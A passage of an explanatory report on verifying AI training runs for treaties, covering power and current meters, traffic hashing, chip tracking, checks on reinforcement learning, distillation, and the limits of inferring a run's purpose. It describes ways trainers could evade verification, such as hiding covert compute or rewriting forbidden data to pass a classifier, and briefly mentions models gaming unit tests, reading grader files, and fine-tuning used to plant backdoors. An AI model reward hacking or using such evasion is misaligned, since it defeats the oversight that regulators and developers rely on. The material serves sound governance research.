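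Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out covert work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and chips perform more operations per second in less precise formats. The worst case assumes that every range is at its extreme at once, which may be impossible for a real workload, but they found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. With the strictest additional checks, which include re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, the worst-case figure fell to 0.059.

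The best case is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for the largest clusters. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s over a year, about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations could go undetected. However, this calculation uses only total energy, and moment-to-moment changes in power contain more information.

### Hashing the traffic at the boundary

A hidden model is of little use to its owner if neither the model nor its results can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) therefore proposes monitoring every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. A gateway device hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the trainer keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The trainer must then bring the matching data to a secure facility and show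 that declared work produced it, for instance by replaying a customer's request through the declared model.

The device also alters the timing of packets and rewrites parts of their headers, because a trainer could hide messages in either. Passive optical splitters let the trainer see everything sent to the verifier and confirm that only hashes leave. The two sides don't need a processor they both trust, which is hard to find when each suspects the other's suppliers.

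The chance of finding a false record follows the same formula as for randomly chosen training steps. With 3,200 challenges and 0.1% of records false, it is

$$1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 96\%$$

The probability doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, so a busy data centre needs no more challenges than a quiet one. But a 100-gigabit link at full speed carries about 1,080 terabytes a day, and 0.1% of that is enough to hold a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each. A verifier who wants to prevent a single model from leaving would need many more challenges.

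The design doesn't stop covert training inside the data centre, and it depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other cable or transmitter exists. It also requires the trainer to store everything that crosses the boundary and to reproduce its models' outputs exactly when challenged. Nobody has built the device yet. The designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

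### Looking for training in power and current

When many chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle about once a second, computing at high power and then drawing less while they exchange gradients. Serving customers doesn't produce such a regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect the training cycle.

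They simulated a data centre in which 90% of the AI workload was either one large training run or serving customers, with smaller training jobs in the background. Their method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and looks for a frequency that stands out in frame after frame. It allows the frequency to drift, because training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks become congested. They set the detection threshold so that it would flag 1% of recordings without a large training run.

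The method detected 96% to 100% of ordinary training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter can be cheap because it needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest operator would face about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's recordings into a single verdict. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms.

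All of these results come from simulated data. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the simulated customer service themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. An alarm shows only that something in the building has a steady rhythm. Some kinds of large-scale customer service also have one, and so would a fine-tuning job that the rules allow.

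In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a different idea on real hardware. The verifier records what permitted work looks like and investigates anything that looks different, rather than looking for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had suggested this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, records how much power the chips draw during approved work, and afterwards needs only the power readings.

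Kimpson clamped a sensor around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts and generating text, plus idle time. A statistical model learned the normal pattern from recordings of this work alone, with no examples of training. It then scored the current in five-second windows and started an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual.

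The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between periods of text generation. Kimpson excluded four episodes that the recording cut short. The check caught the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In both studies, most attempts to disguise training failed. The most successful disguise in the simulations escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but it increased compute use by 93% in small-scale tests.

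The false-alarm result rests on little data from real service. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the true rate could be as high as six alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 alarms an hour in a cluster of 10,000 chips. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The check raised alarms almost continuously when the chip ran ordinary scientific-style calculations that were not on the list.

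The check depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left some declared work out of the recordings that define the normal pattern but used it to set the alarm level, the check missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. A verifier who only waited for alarms could not have told it apart from a working system. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recordings, make them on several days, and regularly run known training to confirm that the alarm goes off. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a data centre that serves many models to millions of people.

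### Combining several layers

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using up to six layers of verification at once. Each layer is a set of measures meant to meet all four subgoals introduced earlier, from checking that declarations about training runs are true to finding hidden data centres.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Insecure chips may need replacing |
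| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, with replay of declared work | Power use and other physical measurements | Imprecise, and probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
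| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Difficult for other countries to check |

The sensors make up for what replay misses, because they can indicate that chips did extra work, though not what it was.

If three layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch 97% of violations. In practice, some failures would be related. For example, a state could weaken all three of the layers that rely on staff by restricting a secret project to a small group of closely watched people. But those layers also help protect the technical ones, because tampering with chips or sensors requires people who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. They expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

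Scher and Thiergart combine their measures in sequence. Inspectors first locate the AI chips, then exclude those that could not contribute to a large training run. They replay declared work and classify activity on the remaining chips until the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a violation. Excluding chips this way is becoming harder because developers are getting better at spreading one run over many small clusters.

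Their most practical suggestion is to physically prevent large training runs. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers, because text passes easily through a slow connection. But training a model across groups in the usual way would be too slow, because the groups would have to exchange gradients at every step, and these take up 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. Inspectors could check the cabling and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code or weights. The limits would hamper permitted services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around them.

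Many of the technical measures in both proposals need years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace them in the meantime, if governments will grant it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could also start soon, since regulators already use them in other fields.

### Chips that nobody declared

Snapshots, accounting, meters and network taps all require the verifier to know where the chips are, so an undeclared cluster would have none of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves finding such clusters to others.

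Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and a trainer could spread a run over several ordinary-looking sites. Chip production is much easier to watch. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Monitors could count the chips there and record every later transfer in a directory of owners. If some went missing, the last recorded holder would have to account for them. Inspectors would test the directory by asking to see randomly chosen chips.

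The directory would have to be very accurate. At 45% utilisation, about 700 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 1% of them were missing from the directory, those chips could perform more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Finding the current owners of chips sold before tracking began would be especially difficult, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible for many of these chips.

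New chips could come with a lock that stops them from working unless the verifier regularly renews a licence. A hidden cluster of such chips would soon become useless. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The lock would also have to withstand tampering by an owner with years of physical access, and it would do nothing about the millions of chips already in use. For those, a verifier would depend heavily on informants, intelligence agencies and inspections of suspicious sites.

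## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the methods described so far were designed for pretraining, in which a model learns from a dataset that exists before the run begins. Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

Much of a model's ability now comes from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figures come from Anthropic's chief science officer, who was responding to a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) objected in *Measuring model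 capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning does not affect this loss.

Reinforcement learning can also take most of the compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the model it started from. The article draws the same conclusion about frontier labs in general, but one company's disclosure can't establish that.

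### When the model writes its own training data

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question. A program or a separate reward model scores them, and the software compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Many versions also rescale $A_i$. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.25, so each wrong answer has an $A_i$ of −0.25. If the trainer falsely records one wrong answer as correct, its $A_i$ rises to about +0.69, and the update makes similar answers more likely.

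The trainer can commit to the questions in advance but not to the answers, which depend on weights that training has not yet produced. A seed computed from the dataset therefore can't cover them. The trainer has to commit to the answers as they appear, and the transcript needs several new kinds of entry:

- each answer, with the version of the weights that wrote it and the random seed and settings used
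- the reward program or reward model, and every score
- the results of any tools that the model used, such as a web search
- the answers that the trainer discarded

Discarded answers matter because a trainer could generate many genuine answers and keep only those with some trait it wanted to teach. But discarding answers is also a normal part of training. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns almost nothing from them, so trainers often drop the group and generate more.

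Tool calls are harder to replay than arithmetic because a web page may have changed by the time a verifier repeats the search, so the transcript has to store what the tool returned. Some developers already keep such records for their own use. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments, that looked for signs of cheating by the model, such as attempts to read the grader's files. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* that Anthropic has thousands of environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

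However, a stored result may be false. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, kept a hash-chained record of reinforcement learning on two small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Replaying the recorded actions reproduced the recorded results. But Liu points out that such a replay doesn't recover the weights or gradients and can't show that whoever kept the record was honest. The release checklist in *FSPO* (2026) makes a similar distinction, marking the replayed environment steps as "verified" and the trainer's side only as "recorded".

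### Checking that the claimed weights wrote an answer

A language model generates one token at a time, but a verifier who has the finished answer can run all of it through the model at once, which is much faster. TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, relies on this. Every 32 tokens, the machine generating the text takes the output of the model's last hidden layer and packs the 128 largest values and their positions into a 258-byte fingerprint. It keeps the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint.

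*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) set the tolerance by counting how many of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 values. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, even a short one to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. A limit of 38 separated the two groups, and the full test made no errors in the experiments. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds.

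TOPLOC has two weaknesses that matter for reinforcement learning. Ong and colleagues warn that small updates to a model's weights are much harder to detect, and successive versions of a model in a reinforcement-learning run differ by small updates. TOPLOC also doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A trainer could take text from a person or another model, run it through the claimed weights and get a valid fingerprint.

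Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address the authorship problem by checking the random choice of each token. The model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. Common software adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise, so almost no freedom remains. If the record shows token $t$, its divergence is

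$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

For example, at a temperature of 1, "yes" might have a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, while "no" has 1.9 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so "no" should be chosen. If the record shows "yes", the divergence is 0.1. The verifier averages this over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs, in which more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

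The method adds no computation for the party generating the text. It distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that some of the model's stored intermediate results had been rounded to 8 bits. For a model with 30 billion weights, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the two sides used different chips. Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether the method can tell one reinforcement-learning checkpoint from the next. A rule also has to fix the seeds, or the trainer could try many seeds and keep the answers it prefers.

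### Checking the score

When a program scores the answers, for instance by running unit tests on code, the verifier can usually run it again. For reward models, which are themselves neural networks, *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model gave a particular score to a particular answer. In tests on reward models with one to eight billion weights and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

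At that speed, proving the scores of 4,096 answers one after another would take 57 hours to almost ten days. Prime Intellect's 2025 run used that many answers in each round of training, and one round of updates took about 22 minutes. Proving a random 1% would take 34 minutes to 2.3 hours. The proofs also require converting the reward models to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted models agreed with the originals about which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases. The proofs would match the scores used in training only if the trainer used the converted model there too. The proof begins after software has turned the text into numbers, so the verifier has to check that step separately.

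A score can be calculated correctly and still reward the wrong behavior. Models learn to exploit quick checks such as unit tests, and more thorough checks take too many resources to run on every answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study which answers to check more thoroughly and how to change the scores of answers found to exploit the quick check. If a trainer used such audits, a verifier would also need a record of which answers were audited, because the changed scores affect the model's updates.

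Scores are even harder to check when tasks are long. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a single attempt at the most demanding tasks may exceed a million tokens and end in one pass-or-fail score. The trainer can falsify that score by changing one bit, while a verifier may have to process a million tokens to check the answer that was scored.

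### Checking the update, and the whole run

Once the answers and scores are fixed, a verifier can replay an update like any other training step, either within a tolerance or bit for bit. But often some machines generate the answers while others update the weights, so the answers may come from older weights. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights this way, using volunteers' computers around the world to generate the answers. Sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average, so the volunteers' computers used weights at least two rounds old. A verifier therefore needs to know which version generated each answer and needs a 62-gigabyte copy of that version. In the researchers' tests on a smaller model, delays of up to four rounds did not slow learning.

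INTELLECT-2 is the closest anyone appears to have come to a verified reinforcement-learning run, but its checks covered only part of the process.

| Part of the run | What Prime Intellect checked | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | That each volunteer's questions matched an assigned seed | Earlier filtering of the dataset |
| Answers | TOPLOC fingerprints on a random sample, and whether the token probabilities looked normal | Text from elsewhere that the model considers likely |
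| Scores | That each fell within set bounds | A wrong answer marked correct |
| Updates | Nothing, since its own machines made them | Any part of the calculation |

Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%, and checking a submission usually took less than a minute. These checks protected Prime Intellect from dishonest volunteers. A regulator would need to detect cheating by the company running the training, so it would also need independent checks of the scores and updates.

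### Why compute limits fit these stages poorly

The formula $6ND$ counts the compute used to update a model on $D$ tokens. In INTELLECT-2, generating the answers took 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, so counting only the updates would miss about 82% of the compute. Chip utilisation is also harder to predict than in pretraining. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining. The fourfold range for reinforcement learning gives a trainer more room to hide other work.

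Slowing the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart describe, would also be less effective, because machines that generate answers don't exchange gradients. They only need a new copy of the weights from time to time, which INTELLECT-2 sent over the internet.

Training methods also differ in how much ability they add per unit of compute, which Epoch AI identified in 2025 as a problem for compute-based policies. Radar Digital reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is below the threshold in California's SB 53.

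Fine-tuning can take even less compute. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 70 minutes at full capacity. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow 2.4 million such runs, though a single run could be enough to remove a model's refusals or plant a backdoor.

A declared run of this size is easy to check because the verifier can repeat all of it. Attested replay and VeriLoRA's proofs allow checking without exposing the weights. An undeclared run is very hard to find. If each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average, as in the earlier example of Shavit's scheme, the chance of any snapshot capturing the run would be about 0.5%, however many chips shared the work.

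The starting weights are another gap. *Trusting What You Cannot See* assumes that the provider has published a trusted hash of the base model, but a verifier may also need to know how that model was trained. For INTELLECT-2, a chain of trust would have to cover the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 and the reinforcement learning that turned it into QwQ-32B, Prime Intellect's starting model.

### Distillation

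In distillation, a trainer teaches one model using another model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, began as a Qwen model and learned to reason from text written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A transcript of that training could be completely accurate without showing where the reasoning ability came from. It would record the text and a modest amount of compute, but none of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1.

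A chain of trust for starting weights doesn't close this gap, because the student model acquires the ability from its training data. A rule could require the trainer to name the model that wrote each document and supply that model's training transcript. With the teacher model's weights and sampling seeds, a verifier could use Karvonen and colleagues' method to test whether it wrote the text. But a trainer who collected the text from a rival's chatbot would not have the weights or seeds. A trainer could also pass off the text as human writing. Neither replay nor memorisation tests would detect this, because the student model did train on that text.

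Another model can also influence reinforcement learning without writing any of the answers. Its judgements can be used to train a reward model, whose scores then shape the model being trained. It can also help select the questions. Jaghouar and colleagues used a small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to filter INTELLECT-2's training problems by difficulty. A verifier tracing where a model's abilities came from would also need to know the origin of these helper models.

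## What a verified transcript shows about the purpose of a run

If every check described so far succeeds, the verifier has confirmed that the finished weights follow from the declared data and settings, that the run stayed within its compute limit, and that the company's chips did no other work. The verifier still doesn't know why the company trained the model. For example, if a treaty permits AI for teaching but forbids AI for cyberattack, a company that obeys the treaty and one that breaks it could hand over the same transcript.

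A training step turns weights, optimizer state, a batch of data and some settings into new weights. The trainer's purpose is not one of the inputs. A company could state its purpose in the log, but the calculation doesn't use that statement, so editing it would not affect whether a replay matches.

More formally, a check is some procedure $V$ that the verifier applies to the transcript $T$. If runs A and B have the same transcript, then for every possible $V$

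$$T_A = T_B \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr[V(T_A) = \text{pass}] = \Pr[V(T_B) = \text{pass}]$$

The statement uses probabilities because many checks sample steps at random. It applies to replay, zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware, so better cryptography can't get around it. Similarly, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) leaves out international agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, because other states cannot verify them.

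### Two runs with one transcript

Harmful and beneficial training may differ only in code and data, as Shavit observed, and sometimes they don't differ even there.

Suppose an education company wants a small model that helps beginners with programming and runs on school laptops. It trains a network with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of public code and tutorials. This takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual formula, which is about six and a half hours on 64 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

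A government laboratory, meanwhile, wants to train a model that a treaty forbids, one with 500 billion weights for breaking into computer networks. Before the months-long training run, the laboratory tests its recipe on a small model, which it declares as a teaching tool. It uses the same public dataset and settings as the other organisation. If both organisations also use the same random seed and bitwise-reproducible software, every checkpoint in one record has the same hash as its counterpart in the other. The chip serial numbers and start times differ, but they show only who trained the model and when.

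The laboratory wants a finding from its run, for instance that the loss falls as predicted at a learning rate of 0.0003. The model is a by-product, and the laboratory can actually give it to schools. Hashing the data centre's traffic wouldn't expose the pilot either, because an engineer can memorise the finding and leave the building with it.

A single run could have both a permitted and a forbidden purpose, even within one company. One department could ship the model to schools while another used the results to plan the forbidden system.

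### When a purpose leaves marks

Although nobody can calculate a run's purpose from its transcript, the transcript can still be evidence of it. Bayes' rule shows how much:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{forbidden} \mid T)}{\Pr(\text{permitted} \mid T)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{forbidden})}{\Pr(\text{permitted})} \times \frac{\Pr(T \mid \text{forbidden})}{\Pr(T \mid \text{permitted})}$$

The left side is the odds that the purpose is forbidden, given the transcript. The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone looked at the transcript. The last fraction is the probability of such a transcript if the purpose is forbidden, divided by its probability if the purpose is permitted. If makers of teaching tools and planners of forbidden systems are equally likely to choose these data and settings, that fraction is 1 and the transcript doesn't change the odds.

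Other transcripts are more informative. Suppose the laboratory trained 30 small models in five sizes, changing the learning rate a little each time. Perhaps 60% of trainers who were planning a much larger model would do this, but only 5% of those who just wanted a teaching tool. The transcript then raises the odds that the laboratory was planning a larger model by a factor of 12. A verifier who initially thought this 5% likely would now think it about 39% likely, which justifies some questions but not an accusation.

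Training data and rewards can show a run's purpose more clearly. Few school projects need radar recordings, reports of weapons tests, or a reinforcement-learning program that awards a point whenever the model takes control of another computer. Even that program has an innocent use, because security firms break into their clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do.

A trainer who expects an inspection can avoid leaving many of these signs. The laboratory could spread its 30 runs over several front companies, or test its recipe only on ordinary code. Hiding the purpose is probably easiest early in a project, when the trainer is still looking for a recipe that works in general. It becomes harder if the trainer has to train the final system on the forbidden task itself. But if general programming skill is enough for the task, the trainer may never need to include anything suspicious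 in the training.

The table grades seven claims that a trainer might make about a declared run, assuming that the verifier's checks of the transcript are sound.

| Claim | What the verifier can establish | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | The number of operations, from the model's size and the tokens processed | Firm |
| Architecture | The layers and their dimensions, which must reproduce the logged updates | Firm |
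| No reinforcement-learning phase | That the updates followed the declared procedure | Firm, if the rule defines the phase well |
| Share of data that a classifier flags | The share, within a margin of error | Firm about the classifier's verdicts, weaker about the content |
| Reward target | Which program or model gave the scores, and what they were | Partial |
| Intended use | Whether the data, settings and related runs fit the stated use | Indirect evidence only |
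| Later use | Nothing, because it hasn't happened yet | Uncheckable from the transcript |

A rule against reinforcement learning needs a careful definition because a trainer can get much the same effect with training that looks like fine-tuning in the log. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the software multiplies each answer's gradient by its score, so wrong answers contribute nothing. The trainer can produce an update in the same direction by having the model write answers, throwing away the wrong ones and training on the rest as ordinary text. Making the trainer commit to the dataset in advance doesn't prevent this, since the trainer can split the work into many short runs and commit to a fresh dataset before each. A ban on reinforcement learning also wouldn't keep out abilities that a model learned by distillation.

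Reward targets get only a partial grade because even an exact scoring rule may not show what the trainer hopes to gain from it. A program that runs unit tests rewards code that passes them, whatever the code is for. If a neural network gives the scores, even the target is uncertain, because nobody can reliably tell from its weights what it will reward in a new situation.

A training transcript can't show how a model will be used later. A model honestly trained as a teaching tool can be used in an attack a week after its release, and its transcript will still be accurate. Shavit notes that people can copy a model's weights without being detected and run them on consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread widely. Even a complete log of a model's use might not show whether that use was legitimate. Harack and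 colleagues give the example of a security tester and a criminal who both ask a model to find flaws in software. Only the tester's request is legitimate, but the model may do exactly the same calculation for both.

### What a classifier shows about the data

Claims about data seem to come closest to claims about purpose. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a trainer promise, before the run, that a public classifier will flag no more than a certain share of the training data. A classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as those that contain instructions for attacking computers and those that don't. To check the promise, the verifier samples documents at random from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves how the classifier labels each one without disclosing the documents.

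Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share in the sample is likely to be from the share in the whole dataset. If the classifier flags a share $q$ of the dataset and a share $\hat{q}$ of a random sample of $n$ documents, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{q} - q| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 99% confidence, the right side has to equal 0.01, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2n}}$$

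With a sample of 10,000 documents, $\varepsilon$ is 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points. If the classifier flags 210 of them, or 2.1%, the verifier can be 99% confident that it would flag between 0.5% and 3.7% of the whole dataset. That is enough to conclude that the dataset meets a 5% limit, but not a 3% limit. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would require a sample of about 2.6 million documents.

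The inequality is loose when the share $q$ is close to zero. If the classifier flags none of the 10,000 sampled documents, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit. The chance of drawing no flagged document is $(1-q)^{10000}$, which falls to 1% when $q$ is 0.046%. In a dataset of 100 million documents, that is still 46,000 documents, and a few hundred might be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

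All these figures describe the classifier's verdicts, and classifiers make mistakes. Let $s$ be the true share of forbidden documents, $t$ the chance that the classifier flags a forbidden document, and $f$ the chance that it flags a harmless one. The share it flags is

$$q = ts + f(1 - s)$$

Suppose $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 1%. The classifier flags 1% of the documents in a clean dataset, and about 1.4% if 0.5% of the documents are forbidden. That difference is well inside the margin of 1.6 points, even though a dataset of 100 million documents would contain 500,000 forbidden ones. Running the classifier on every document would remove the sampling error, but a clean dataset with slightly more confusing documents, on which $f$ was 1.4%, would still produce the same flag rate.

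A dishonest trainer can also lower $t$. Because the classifier is public, the trainer can run it on each forbidden document and keep rewriting the document until it passes. The sample would then give a precise estimate of a meaningless number. Baker and colleagues warn that a trainer might disguise biological sequences in this way, and they suggest several tests for disguised data:

- comparing how often each token appears with what is normal for that kind of text
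- tracing a random sample of documents to a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated them
- measuring how well an existing model predicts the data, as a sign of how much they resemble ordinary training data
- having a capable AI model read the data and look for anything suspicious

They also warn that an unusual language or a new kind of synthetic data can look odd for innocent reasons, and that a cheat might have planted material in a public dataset or bribed a supplier.

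Keeping the classifier secret would make rewriting much harder. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that a trainer who knows the details of a test can obey the letter of a rule while violating its spirit. He proposes running secret tests on secret data in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The trainer would then have to accept a verdict from a test it had never seen, and that test might be secretly designed to find trade secrets. Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" reduces that risk. Harack and colleagues also want research on ways to show that a private test does what its owner claims, though they acknowledge that such methods may never be perfect.

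Even a perfect classifier would identify only what the training data contains, and most content has many uses. Number theory is useful for designing codes and for breaking them. A model trained on millions of corrected programming errors can help repair software or attack computers that still run the old version. Harack and colleagues warn that training on unproblematic data alone might produce dangerous abilities, since widely known facts about biology, chemistry and nuclear physics could be enough for a model to work out the rest. A verifier could therefore confirm that a dataset contained nothing forbidden and still know little about what the trainer wanted the model for.

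### Replacing purpose with rules about computation

One response, which Harack and colleagues favour, is for a treaty to forbid certain data, certain algorithms or more than a certain amount of compute, rather than training for a purpose such as cyberattack. A verifier can check all three. Their examples include bans on data that could help people make biological or cyber weapons and on reinforcement-learning methods that produce agents able to plan far ahead.

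They suggest that the verifier check three things: that the declared plan for the run follows the rules, that the model came from that plan, and that the finished model lacks forbidden abilities. The first check can take place before training starts. The trainer's chips could stay locked until the verifier had examined the plan in a secure facility and licensed it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would then enforce limits during the run by including a running total in each proof.

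Arms control has long used measurable proxies for intent. Shavit compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, material for bombs. Inspectors can infer intent from the enriched uranium itself, because most reactor fuel contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons material contains about 90%. No known measurement separates harmless from harmful training so well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes computing power as much more "dual-use" than fissile material, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

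Rules about computation sensibly permit both of the identical runs, so the verifier doesn't have to find out what either was for. A pilot with a billion weights does little damage by itself. If the treaty limits training to 10²⁵ FLOP, the laboratory breaks it only when it trains the large model. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run of that size is much harder to hide.

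Harack's 2026 article goes further and suggests that a state could credibly show that its civilian computing resources serve civilian rather than military purposes. That assurance would be very valuable, since fear of a rival's secret military projects is one of the main reasons for wanting verification. But it is possible only if the treaty first defines "civilian" as a list of properties that a program can check. A model that plans delivery routes can do the same arithmetic whether the deliveries go to supermarkets or to an army. Knowing who the customers are would help to tell the two uses apart, but that information comes from outside the computer, and a state could invent customers.

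### Harmless work forbidden, harmful work missed

Critics object that such stand-ins block harmless training runs and allow dangerous ones. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop a hospital consortium from training a very large model to read medical scans, but would permit a small model that guides armed drones. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, acknowledge that limits on FLOP or benchmark scores may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. They list a restriction on weapons data as one way to limit military AI, but add that small models are often enough for narrow military uses, and their methods may not detect small-scale training.

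Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between precision and secrecy. Blunt measures, such as limiting the connections between chips, reveal almost nothing about the owner's work but hamper many activities the treaty isn't meant to restrict. More precise rules would avoid this, but the verifier would need access to far more of the owner's secrets to check compliance.

Progress in algorithms makes the errors worse. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. If the treaty's limit stays at 10²⁵, it will no longer prevent anyone from building a model with that ability, but lowering it to match would also forbid every harmless run between the two figures. Harack and colleagues therefore want treaties to provide for rapid revision. They point out that a limit might also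 need to rise if research showed that only much larger models were dangerous.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to keep a specific ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could instead be used to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A stand-in that works for a few years could be good enough for this, but not for a permanent ban.

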